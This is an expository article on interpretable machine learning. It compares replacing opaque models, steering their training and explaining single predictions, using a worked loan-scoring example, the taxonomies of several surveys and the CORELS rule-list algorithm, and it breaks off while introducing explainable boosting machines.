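# Three ways to explain learned decisions: replacing the model, steering its training, and explaining single predictions

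## What a learned decision is and what explaining it means

Explainable artificial intelligence, or interpretable machine learning, is the study of methods that help people understand what a trained computer model decides. A model here is a function, fitted to data, that turns an input into a score or a decision. Lenders use models to judge credit applications, and American courts consult them on bail and parole. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) trace the wish to understand models to the regression formulas of the early nineteenth century, which statisticians kept simple from the start, and date the present surge of research to about 2015.

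Researchers can explain learned decisions by replacing the model with an understandable one, training the model differently, or explaining one output at a time, but they have not always agreed on what explaining a decision means. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that many papers claimed their models were interpretable without defining the term.

### From past records to a decision

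Suppose a lender keeps records of past borrowers. Each record holds features, which are the facts about a person that the model will take as input, and an outcome, which is whether the person repaid. An engineer picks a general form of function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure then tunes the parameters so that the function's outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) describe training in general terms as selecting, from a set H of candidate functions, one function h* that approximates the true function f from inputs to outcomes.

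A score fitted to minimize error tends toward the repayment rate among similar people. Suppose 100 past borrowers look alike on every recorded feature, and 50 of them repaid. Repayment counts as 1 and default as 0, and error is the squared difference between score and outcome. Giving the whole group a score of 0.7 produces an average error of 0.29. A score of 0.5 gives the lowest possible average error, 0.25. To turn scores into decisions, the lender needs a threshold, a score at or above which it approves the loan.

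This procedure does not favour functions that a person can follow. Lipton points out that the usual training objective is to minimise error, and that the usual tests need only the predictions and the true outcomes. Some firms restrict the form of the function anyway. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models by logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of features through a fixed curve, and cites interpretability as a reason.

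Without such a restriction, the result may be a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term for a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. Complexity grows quickly as features are added. Three yes-or-no features make eight possible inputs, and anyone can print the output for each, but 130 such features make about 10³⁹. *How the machine thinks* adds technical illiteracy as another source of opacity, since most of the people affected by a formula cannot read it, even if an engineer can at a glance.

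Secrecy and complexity need different remedies, as a dispute in Austria showed. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet would not give details and claimed the algorithm was a trade secret, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in February 2025 that a firm making such a claim must give the material to a court or supervisory authority, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, so a customer who is given the formula may still not understand the decision.

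### The loan example

An invented lender makes these ideas concrete. It records three features of each applicant, each either 1 or 0: A for a steady income, B for low debt, C for a long credit history. All eight combinations are equally common. The model computes

score = 0.2 + 0.2A + 0.1C + 0.4AB

and the lender approves loans from 0.55 up. Every applicant starts at 0.2. A steady income adds 0.2 and a long history adds 0.1. The last term counts only when A and B are both 1, so low debt is worth 0.4 to someone with a steady income and nothing to anyone else. The score equals the actual repayment rate in the data for each combination, which means that nobody could predict repayment better from these three features.

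| A: steady income | B: low debt | C: long credit history | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | approve |

Only applicants with both a steady income and low debt get a loan. Credit history shifts every score by 0.1 and never changes a decision.

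The formula is small so that a reader can check any explanation against it by hand. It stands in for a function too large to read, so we assume that neither the lender's staff nor its customers can understand it. One applicant has a steady income, high debt and a long credit history (101 in the table). The score is 0.5, the lender refuses the loan, and the applicant asks why.

### Four questions behind one "why"

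The applicant may want to know how the model works in general, or why it gave this particular score. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) draw this distinction in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, and the two answers can differ even for a formula this short. Low debt raises the score by 0.2 on average over all eight combinations, but no single applicant's score changes by that amount. Low debt would raise the refused applicant's score by 0.4, to 0.9, and so reverse the decision, but it would not change the score of someone without a steady income.

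European courts have had to choose between these readings. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, reports that an Amsterdam appeal court required disclosure only of aggregate weights, which hold over all cases, while an Advocate General in a German credit-scoring case also asked for the reasons behind the individual result. The CJEU has since moved toward the individual case, suggesting that people be told how far a change in their own data would have led to a different result.

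Knowing exactly how the 0.5 came about does not tell the applicant whether the refusal was justified. Half of the people with this record repay, but the lender turns all of them away because of the threshold it chose. If a default costs the lender L and a repaid loan earns it G, lending breaks even at the repayment rate p where pG = (1 − p)L. A threshold of 0.55 therefore fits a lender that loses about 1.2 times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan. Someone can defend or attack that reason for the threshold, but it appears nowhere in the model. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable.

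Górski holds that only a justification fulfils consumers' legal right to an explanation. The argument is that people expect a judge to give facts, legal provisions and the reasoning that connects them, not the firing pattern of the judge's neurons. Formulas, weights and source code are likewise no use to a borrower. This seems right about what borrowers need, but the comparison with judges is weaker, because a lender could offer respectable reasons that had no part in producing the score, and the applicant could not tell. *Record Sufficiency* makes the related point that one cannot contest a rule or an input that nobody recorded. So the justification still depends on someone having established how the score was produced.

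Another question is how the world works, for example why people with high debt default more often. We can't learn this from the loan model, even though its scores match the repayment rates perfectly. Debt itself may make repayment harder. Or careful budgeters may both avoid debt and repay loans, in which case an applicant whose uncle clears the debt would see their score rise from 0.5 to 0.9 with little change in their real chance of repaying. In a real example from Lipton, people can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits without changing what they spend. He also describes a medical model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. The prediction was correct because those patients had received more aggressive treatment, but using it to decide who needed less care would have put them in danger.

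Oh and Jin argue that improving the model or the explanation cannot close this gap. Checking the model means comparing its predictions with outcomes, and checking the explanation means comparing it with the model. Neither check tests what causes the outcomes, so a causal claim needs other evidence, such as an experiment. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest hypotheses worth testing.

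### Fidelity, faithfulness and simulatability

An explanation of the whole model or of a single score can be wrong about the model. The simplest check is fidelity, the share of inputs on which an explaining model gives the same output as the model it explains. In the loan example, the rule "approve anyone with a steady income and low debt" matches all eight decisions, so its fidelity is 100%. The rule "approve anyone with a steady income and a long credit history" differs from the model on 110 and 101, so its fidelity is 75%. The rule "refuse everyone" also reaches 75%, so the overall figure can be misleading. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of such measures, notes that some researchers compute fidelity separately for each class of output when the classes are unequal in size. By that measure, "refuse everyone" scores 100% on refusals and 0% on approvals.

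Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects the computation that produced the output, which requires more than matching the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They also point out that much work in the field assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If that were true, perfect fidelity to a model's outputs would guarantee faithfulness.

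A rule can agree with a model on every record and still use different features. Suppose the lender's clientele changed so that low debt and a long credit history always went together. Only four combinations would then occur: 000, 100, 011 and 111. The income-and-history rule would agree with the model on all of them, raising its fidelity from 75% to 100%, although the model's approvals would still depend on debt. The rule would still approve the refused applicant, whose combination of high debt and a long history is missing from these records.

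Rudin's example of the same failure comes from criminal justice. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its outputs, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so the fitted model could use race to match the scores even if COMPAS used only age and criminal history. She does not claim to know that it did, because the formula is secret and a model can match the scores without using the same inputs.

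*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven language models answering yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each pair of models, the researchers measured agreement on the answers, including how strongly each model leaned toward yes or no, and agreement on how those leanings shifted when they deleted one sentence at a time. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the median pair reached 0.72 on the answers and 0.45 on the effect of the deletions. Part of the agreement on answers arises because two competent models will agree wherever both know the right answer, and the gap between the two figures narrowed once the researchers allowed for that.

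An explanation can also be faithful to a model without being accurate about the data. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear formula to imitate it. The formula accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's outputs but only 67% of the variation in actual costs, while a linear formula fitted directly to the costs accounted for 78%.

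The literature does not consistently distinguish between these words. *Unifying VXAI* calls the matching of outputs "output faithfulness", while *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reserves "faithful" for an imitation that equals the original on every input in the domain of interest. This is the strongest possible fidelity, and it is useful because it shows what the model would do on any other input in that domain. But a printed list of the eight loan scores also matches the formula on every input, although it shares none of the formula's arithmetic steps.

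Simulatability is how easily a person can work out the model's output from the input and the explanation. Lipton gives a strict version, in which a person must be able to take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. A person can do this by hand for the loan formula, but may not be able to for a decision tree with thousands of branches, even though decision trees are usually considered simple models.

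Experimenters usually test simulatability by asking people to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In a study of bird classifiers, *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) counted a success whenever the participant's choice matched the model's, even if both had named the wrong bird. Only two of the five explanation methods in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) clearly helped people predict the model's output, and each helped in just one kind of test. The ratings people gave the explanations did not predict which ones would help.

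Researchers disagree about how simulatability relates to faithfulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats it as a special case of faithfulness, while Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, treat it as a measure of usefulness. The loan example supports the second view, because the explanation "steady income and low debt" lets anybody predict every decision but leaves out the credit history that the model adds into every score.

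Poché and colleagues also found that participants may score well without any help from the explanation. They used language models in place of human participants, a common way to save money, and split the test items evenly between the explained model's right and wrong answers. A participant that ignored the explained model and always gave the true answer would score 0.5. Given only the task and the names of the possible answers, with no explanation, the language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets. When the researchers hid the names behind neutral labels, a dummy explanation that only revealed what the labels meant scored higher than every real method. They advise testers to include extra cases that the explained model gets wrong, since on the others a participant can match the model by knowing the right answer.

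## The three families defined, and how Molnar's survey divides the field

Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, sort the ways of explaining learned decisions into three groups. Some researchers explain the whole model or replace it with an understandable one, some steer it during training to make it more explainable, and some explain only single predictions. Explaining a whole model and replacing it need separate definitions, because a lender that explains its model instead of replacing it keeps using it. This gives four optimisation problems, each a variation on ordinary training.

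### The families as optimisation problems

Number the past borrowers from 1 to n. Borrower i has features xᵢ and an outcome yᵢ. S(a, b) is the error of giving output a when the target is b, for instance the squared difference. Burkart and Huber write ordinary training as a search:

minimise over h in H: (1/n) Σ S(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The sign Σ adds up the errors of all n borrowers, and H is again the set of candidate functions.

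A replacement comes from the same search in a smaller set G, which holds only functions that a person can follow, such as decision trees at most three questions deep:

minimise over g in G: (1/n) Σ S(g(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This formula doesn't include a black box, so g is judged only against the data. In the loan example, let G contain the additive formulas, in which each feature adds a fixed amount. The best of them is 0.1 + 0.4A + 0.2B + 0.1C. It misses every repayment rate by 0.1 because it cannot make the effect of low debt depend on income. Its average squared error is 0.195, compared with 0.185 for the original model. It gives the refused applicant 0.6, which is above the threshold of 0.55, so the applicant would get the loan if the lender adopted it.

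For a global surrogate, the target changes. From here on, f stands for the black box, and X for a collection of |X| inputs:

minimise over g in G: (1/|X|) Σ S(g(x), f(x)), summed over the x in X

The recorded outcomes no longer appear, and g must now match f's outputs. Guidotti and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, calculate accuracy and fidelity the same way, changing only the target. The explanation is supposed to hold for all inputs, but in practice X is the training data or a sample that resembles it.

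The best additive surrogate for the loan model is again 0.1 + 0.4A + 0.2B + 0.1C, because the model's scores equal the repayment rates. This time f still makes the decisions, so the applicant is still refused. The formula they receive would have approved them, though it matches the model's decision for everyone else. When a black box's predictions don't match the data, the two searches produce different formulas, as they did for Eshbaugh's insurance network.

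Steering keeps a large set F of opaque models, such as neural networks, and changes what counts as a good one:

minimise over f in F: L(f) + λΩ(f)

L(f) is the average error on the data, and Ω(f) grows as f becomes harder to explain. The strength λ sets how much extra error the engineer will accept to reduce Ω by one unit. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

*Beyond Sparsity* (2017) contains a concrete Ω. The researchers fit a decision tree that reproduces the network's yes-or-no outputs, then count how many questions the tree needs for an average input. A tree for the loan model starts with income and goes on to debt only if the income is steady. Half the applicants need one question and half need two, so Ω is 1.5. Suppose that F is flexible enough to give each of the eight combinations any score. These are the three candidates that can win:

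| Who gets a loan | L | Ω | Total at λ = 0.005 | Total at λ = 0.01 | Total at λ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income and low debt | 0.1850 | 1.5 | 0.1925 | 0.2000 | 0.2300 |
| Steady income | 0.1881 | 1 | 0.1931 | 0.1981 | 0.2181 |
| Nobody | 0.2081 | 0 | 0.2081 | 0.2081 | 0.2081 |

A weak penalty does not change the decisions. With a penalty of 0.01, training raises the scores of 100 and 101 to the threshold, so the refused applicant gets the loan because of a term unrelated to repayment. At 0.03, the model refuses everyone, which makes it easy to explain but useless to a lender.

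Which model counts as easier to explain depends on the choice of Ω. The additive formula looks simpler than the loan model, but a tree that reproduces its decisions needs 1.75 questions on average, because credit history now matters for people with a steady income and high debt. By this measure, the formula is harder to explain. Not every penalty serves explanation. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) puts the tree penalty where engineers commonly penalize the size of the parameters or the number of nonzero parameters.

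A local explanation uses the surrogate's formula on fewer inputs. N(x) is a neighbourhood of the one input x that needs explaining:

minimise over g in G: (1/|N(x)|) Σ S(g(x′), f(x′)), summed over the x′ in N(x)

The model scores the refused applicant at 0.5. It scores the three records that differ from theirs in one feature at 0.3 (no steady income), 0.9 (low debt) and 0.4 (short history). The formula 0.2 + 0.2A + 0.4B + 0.1C matches all four scores exactly, but it fails for applicants who differ in more features. It gives 0.6 and 0.7 to the two kinds of applicant with low debt and no steady income, whom the model scores at 0.2 and 0.3.

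Some local explanations don't involve g. A counterfactual explanation, for example, is the nearest input on the other side of the threshold, here the same applicant with low debt. Burkart and Huber cover such cases with a more general function, called an explanator, that takes a model and one prediction and returns any kind of explanation. The formula above therefore defines only the local explanations that work by imitating the model locally.

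### Three questions that separate the families

The formulas differ in what they search over, their objective, and where they apply. A reader can classify an unfamiliar method by asking whether it changes the model that makes the decisions, when it acts, and which inputs its explanation must hold for.

| Method | Does the deciding model change? | When does it act? | Over which inputs must the explanation hold? |
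|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Yes, a model from G takes over | In training | All |
| Global surrogate | No | After training | All |
| Steering | Yes, to a different model from F | In training | All, a region or one at a time, depending on Ω |
| Local explanation | No | After training | One input and its surroundings |

The first two columns of answers nearly always go together, but both questions are needed because an engineer can train a neural network, fit a decision tree to its outputs, and then use the tree to make the decisions. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2020) describes this as mimic learning. The tree is fitted after the network's training is over, as a surrogate would be, but it replaces the network.

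A method's family depends on how it is used as well as on its algorithm. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) describe a set of explanation tools they built at IBM Research. One of the tools learns short logical rules from labelled records. The researchers point out that it can also be trained on the predictions of an existing complex model, and the rules it learns are then a surrogate for that model.

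Replacement is a special case of steering in which the penalty Ω is zero for every function in G and infinite for all others. With a finite penalty, training can end on a function outside G. The result is still a neural network that someone has to explain with another tool, though steering should make it easier to explain.

### Molnar's criteria, early and current

Burkart and Huber cite "Molnar (2018)", Christoph Molnar's online book, for the variety of approaches. The book shares its title with the 2020 article by Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl. For steering, Burkart and Huber cite earlier papers of their own.

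Molnar's book began as a side project, he recalls in *Preface by the Author*, and it has changed ever since, so the year 2018 does not identify a fixed text. ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the book's repository to March 2017, and Leanpub's *Interpretable Machine Learning (Third Edition)* lists the last update as March 2025. Other researchers cite the book as 2019 or 2020. An early version of its classification survives in *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, an undated section numbered 2.2. Chapter 2 of Molnar's *Interpretable Machine Learning (Second Edition)* is the general introduction, so the section is probably older than that edition. It is a reasonable guide to what readers found around 2018, but its exact wording may be from another year.

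Molnar sorts methods by four criteria. A method is intrinsic if it makes the model interpretable by restricting its complexity, and post hoc if it analyses the model after training. An engineer can also use a post hoc method on a model that people can already read. Shuffling the values of one feature and measuring how much the error grows, a technique called permutation feature importance, is still post hoc when the model is a small decision tree.

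Molnar also classifies methods by the kind of result they produce, and lists five kinds. In the loan example, the average gain of 0.2 from low debt is a summary statistic for a feature, and a chart of such averages is a summary visualisation. The coefficient 0.4 on AB is part of the model's internals. The record 111, which differs from the refused applicant's only in its low debt, is a data point. The additive surrogate is an interpretable model.

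Molnar also separates model-specific methods, which work for one class of models, from model-agnostic ones, which work for any model. The last criterion is scope, which is whether a method explains one prediction, the whole model, or something in between.

The current edition instead arranges methods in a tree, in the chapter *Methods Overview*. The tree first separates interpretability by design from post hoc methods. It then divides post hoc methods into model-agnostic and model-specific, and only the model-agnostic ones into local and global. A heat map of the pixels behind one neural-network prediction would ordinarily be called local, but it falls under model-specific methods, which the tree doesn't divide that way. Molnar does separately distinguish models that are interpretable entirely, in parts, or only in their single predictions. The kind of result a method produces is no longer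 a criterion.

Molnar describes the model-agnostic methods as one procedure in four steps: sample some data, change it, collect the model's predictions for the changed data, and aggregate them. This procedure can be used to find the average effect of low debt on the loan score. Setting B to 1 in all eight combinations gives an average score of 0.55, and setting it to 0 gives 0.35. The difference is the 0.2 already mentioned, and calculating it doesn't require the formula inside the model.

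Training-time steering has no class of its own in either version. In the early version it would probably count as intrinsic, since a penalty restricts complexity, but Molnar's examples there are short trees and sparse linear models, which people can read without help. The current chapter defines interpretability by design more strictly, as constraining the search to interpretable models, whereas a penalty discourages other models without excluding them. Yet the chapter's list of by-design approaches includes linear models with penalties and neural networks trained to classify images by comparing them with stored examples. Steering fits best if the training is classed as by design and extracting a tree from the finished network is classed as post hoc.

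Molnar would probably not object, since he ends the chapter by conceding that the lines between categories are blurred. One of his examples is a linear model, the standard case of interpretability by design. Multiplying each feature by its coefficient and subtracting the average of that product over the data gives Shapley values, which people usually class as a post hoc, model-agnostic attribution.

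### How other surveys divide the field

Guidotti and colleagues start from the problem someone wants to solve. In reverse engineering, an investigator has a black box's decisions, but usually not its training data, and must reconstruct an explanation. This can mean explaining the model, explaining one outcome, or inspecting how the black box behaves, for example by plotting its output as one input varies. The alternative is to design a transparent box from the data. They leave aside whether the investigator may test new cases on the black box at will, and whether all its features are known, because they found too little research on either question. Both questions matter a great deal to an outsider trying to check a lender.

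Burkart and Huber define five ways to gain interpretability: learning an interpretable model, fitting a global surrogate, fitting a local surrogate, applying an explanator directly to the whole black box, and applying one directly to a single prediction. Steering the model's training is not among the five, although they name it a few pages earlier. They return to it only in prose, where they say that one can force interpretability into a model by limiting its size, by requiring an output to only rise or only fall as an input increases, or by adding penalties.

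Arya and colleagues designed their scheme to help people choose a method. It is a small decision tree, with branches for whether the user needs a single explanation or a dialogue, whether the explanation concerns the data or the model, and whether it covers one case or all of them. They illustrate it with a bank's loan decisions. For a loan officer who wants to check the approval of a customer called Alice, the tree leads to methods that find similar approved customers. For Bob, whom the bank turned down, it leads to methods that name the features he would have to change. For an executive who wants to know whether the deployed model is sensible overall, it leads to a global surrogate.

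Du and colleagues also describe three lines of research, but they divide the field differently from Burkart and Huber. Their lines are inherently interpretable models, post hoc global explanation and post hoc local explanation. They place penalties and other constraints in training under inherently interpretable models, along with mimic learning, which Arya and colleagues class as post hoc. Du and colleagues are right about mimic learning if the extracted tree replaces the network, and Arya and colleagues are right if the network still makes the decisions.

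*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) does give steering a class. It divides methods into passive ones, which start from a trained network, and active ones, which change the architecture or the training, most often through penalties. It lists the tree penalty as an active method that explains the whole network through rules. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) keeps the same division. Both surveys concern neural networks, so their schemes don't have to cover a lender who drops the network and uses a scorecard.

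| Scheme | Replacement | Global surrogate | Steering | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molnar, current edition | By design | Post hoc, agnostic, global | No class; nearest to by design | Post hoc |
| Guidotti and colleagues | Transparent box design | Model explanation | No class; nearest to transparent box design | Outcome explanation |
| Burkart and Huber | Interpretable model learning | Global surrogate fitting | Described, but not defined as a problem | Local surrogate or local explanator |
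| Arya and colleagues | Global, direct | Global, post hoc | No class; restricted networks count as direct | Local, post hoc or self-explaining |
| Du and colleagues | Inherently interpretable | Inherently interpretable, as mimic learning | Inherently interpretable | Post hoc local |
| Zhang and colleagues | Outside the survey | Passive, global | Active | Mostly passive, local |

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) suggests why steering is hard to classify. It describes the intrinsic approach as building the explanation into the model's architecture, and the post hoc approach as explaining a model produced without regard for explanation. A network trained with an explanation penalty fits neither description, because its architecture is ordinary but its makers had explanation in mind. The paper treats optimising models so that their explanations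 become faithful as an emerging paradigm, separate from both.

Surveys also differ in what they mean by "by design." Molnar uses the term for any inherently interpretable model, such as a linear regression or a decision tree. Schwalbe and Finzel (2023), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, reserve it for blended models, which build interpretable parts into an opaque model, and credit that usage to Burkart and Huber.

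### What the critics object to

Søgaard (2021), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, reviewed ten classifications and found every one redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. Søgaard kept the distinction between local and global, with some repair, but rejected the dimensions that each survey had added to the common ones. The example against Molnar's scheme is LIME, which explains a prediction by the coefficients of a small linear model. Those coefficients are both an interpretable model and a set of feature statistics, so LIME has two kinds of result. Listing model-agnostic and post hoc as separate criteria is also partly redundant, since every model-agnostic method is post hoc. Both criticisms are fair, but neither applies to Molnar's current tree, which no longer classifies methods by kind of result and places model-agnostic methods under post hoc ones.

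Søgaard criticizes Guidotti and colleagues for presenting their four problems as separate when they overlap. For example, a researcher who uses a network's gradients to explain one prediction is both inspecting the black box and explaining an outcome.

Søgaard also rejects the line between intrinsic and post hoc, which is a more serious objection to the division used here. For a local method, "post hoc" means after the prediction, and for a global one it means after training. If an engineer trains a small diagnostic model alongside the last round of the main model's training, it is unclear whether that is intrinsic or post hoc. The example shows that timing is a matter of degree. It is less of a threat to a division based on whether the deciding model changes, because the diagnostic model's training either altered the main model's parameters or did not.

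Søgaard's own proposal keeps the local-global distinction and adds one between methods that run the network forward, from input to output, and methods that send signals backward. A method counts as global if it fits parameters to a sample. Read literally, this rule would make LIME global, because LIME fits a linear model to altered copies of the input, but Søgaard lists it as local. The proposal also assumes that a model has already been trained, so it doesn't help someone decide whether to replace one.

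Surveys also disagree about how to classify particular methods. Of six methods that several of Søgaard's ten surveys mention, four have conflicting labels. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, found LIME classified as a surrogate model, as explanation by simplification and as feature importance. Some of this disagreement is only about vocabulary, because "simplification" in those surveys means fitting a surrogate, but surveys also disagree about how methods work. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both score the inputs of a neural network. One survey says that only DeepLIFT works by perturbing inputs, and another says that only integrated gradients does. *Categorical Foundations of Explainable AI* (2023) attributes the existing taxonomies mainly to subjective preference.

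The old axes are still in use. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) sorts methods by stage, type and scope, which are Molnar's early criteria except for the kind of result. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, objects that hybrid methods can carry several valid labels in such schemes. For example, a hybrid method may compute attributions first and then use them to guide the search for a counterfactual. Zhong proposes instead to record the operations performed on the data, the model and the output, along with their order and assumptions.

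A method can have several valid labels, which is a problem only if the scheme allows one label per method. Speith drops that requirement and lets LIME count as both a surrogate and a statement of feature importance. Zhong's records preserve the order of a method's steps, which labels lose, and so show where an error could have entered. But Zhong acknowledges that mapping a method this way does not establish that its explanation is faithful or that anyone understood it.

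### What a classification is good for

Schwalbe and Finzel reviewed more than 50 surveys and judged most earlier taxonomies to be shallow, limited to a subfield, or just chapter outlines. They still think practitioners need a taxonomy to pick a method with the traits a task requires. Speith adds that classifying methods by their inner workings suits people who develop new ones, while classifying them by their results suits people choosing a method for an application, because they usually know what kind of explanation their users want.

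A grid also exposes gaps. Zhang and colleagues found no active method that gives a rule for a single prediction, and Arya and colleagues put question marks in their tree where their own software had no method. Søgaard hopes that classification will also lead to results that hold for a whole class of methods at once, which requires the classes to be exact.

When judging explanations, this division is most useful for deciding what evidence a method needs. A lender who replaces a model has to show how well the new one predicts repayment, and fidelity to the old one hardly matters. For a surrogate, fidelity matters most. A lender who steers training with a penalty should report the error with and without it, and whether the explanations became simpler. A local explanation needs a stated neighbourhood and a check that it holds there. The additive loan formula does tolerably well as a replacement,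 adding 0.01 to the average error. As a surrogate, it matches the model on seven of eight decisions but not on the one the applicant asked about.

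## Training an understandable model to decide instead

A lender who wants a replacement must choose G, the set of functions simple enough to follow, and then find the best function in it. The simplest choices for G are short decision trees and sparse linear scores, which add up a few whole-number points. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) describes a score that other researchers proposed for New York police officers deciding whether to search someone for a weapon. A suspicious object adds 3 points, while a suspicious bulge and sights or sounds of criminal activity add 1 each. The officer searches anyone whose total reaches a fixed threshold.

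Those researchers started from a regression with 7,705 variables, cut it to 98, kept the three with the largest coefficients and rounded those coefficients. This procedure may miss a better three-item score. Most programs that build decision trees have the same weakness. They are greedy, meaning they pick the best first question, then the best second question given the first, and never revise earlier choices.

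### Rule lists with a proof

Angelino and colleagues wrote CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), a program that finds the best rule list and proves that it is the best. A rule list is a chain of if-then statements in which the first statement that fits a case decides it. The rule list CORELS learned from records of police stops in New York predicts a weapon if the stop was on transit authority property, or else if the officer noted a suspicious bulge, or else if the officer noted a suspicious object. Otherwise, it predicts no weapon.

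The program minimises

R = (share of training records predicted wrongly) + λK

where K is the number of rules, not counting the default at the end. With λ = 0.01, a longer list wins only if each extra rule corrects more than 1% of the records.

CORELS first needs a stock of candidate conditions, such as "steady income and low debt". It then searches the possible lists by a method called branch and bound:

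1. Start with the empty list, which makes the same prediction for everyone, and record its cost R as the best so far.
2. Take an unfinished list from a queue and extend it with each unused condition in turn. Each rule predicts whichever outcome is more common among the records it catches.
3. Work out a floor for each extended list, which is the share of records its rules get wrong plus λ for each rule. Later rules see only the records that earlier rules let through, so they can't undo these errors, and they add charges of their own. No continuation can cost less than the floor.
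4. If the floor is at or above the best cost so far, discard the list and all its continuations. Otherwise complete the list with a default prediction, update the best cost if this one is lower, and put the list in the queue.
5. Stop when the queue is empty.

By then the program has examined or ruled out every list, so no list is better than the best one it found. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) points out that the order in which the program takes lists from the queue affects its speed but not how good the final list is.

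With 122 candidate conditions, CORELS examined 28 million unfinished lists in about 36 seconds. Checking all 25 billion lists of up to five rules would have taken nine hours, and checking every list of up to ten rules would have taken 21 million years. Much of the saving comes from counting unavoidable errors in advance. If people with identical records had different outcomes, every model gets at least the smaller group wrong, so the program can add those errors to the minimum it calculates for each unfinished list. Without this step, the same search was far from finished after two hours.

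The loan example is small enough to check by hand. With λ = 0.01, the empty list has an objective value of 0.45, because predicting default for everyone is wrong for 45% of past borrowers. The list "predict repayment for a steady income and low debt, otherwise default" is wrong for 27.5%, and its one rule adds 0.01, which gives 0.285. No model that uses only these three features can be wrong for fewer than 27.5%, because borrowers with identical records had different outcomes. Any other list has at least one rule, so its objective value is at least 0.285.

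This list turns down the refused applicant, even though half of the borrowers with that record repaid and predicting repayment would produce no more errors. That prediction would require a second rule, which would add a penalty of 0.01 without correcting any errors. CORELS also weights all errors equally, although this lender loses more on a default than it gains on a repaid loan. Angelino and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out such costs.

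The certificate proves that a rule list is optimal only for the given training records, candidate conditions and per-rule penalty λ. An engineer who divides age into different ranges, or lowers λ, may get a different optimal list with an equally valid certificate. The certificate doesn't guarantee accuracy on new cases, although in one of the paper's tests the lists were at most about one percentage point more accurate on training records than on new ones.

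The certificate is most useful when the best list is poor, because the lender then knows that a longer search won't help and that it needs other conditions or another kind of model. Proving that a list is the best usually takes much longer than finding it, so an engineer who stops early may well have the best list but no proof. On one set of police stops with λ = 0.01, CORELS found the best list in 0.008 seconds and needed 70 seconds to prove it was the best. With λ = 0.0025, the best lists had six to ten rules, and the times rose to 56 seconds for finding and 1,600 seconds for proving.

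### Sums of curves

CORELS accepts only yes-or-no conditions, so someone has to cut a number such as age into a few ranges beforehand. A generalized additive model gives each feature a curve of its own and adds up the heights of the curves:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

E[y] is the expected outcome (here, the repayment rate), β₀ is a constant, and fⱼ is the curve for feature j. The fixed function g is called the link. For yes-or-no outcomes it is usually the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so that a sum of any size converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. With this link, if all the curves are straight lines, the model is an ordinary logistic regression.

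The explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research, learns these curves by boosting. Boosting adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. Ordinarily, each tree can use whichever features help most. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes how the EBM instead restricts each tree to a single feature and cycles through the features.

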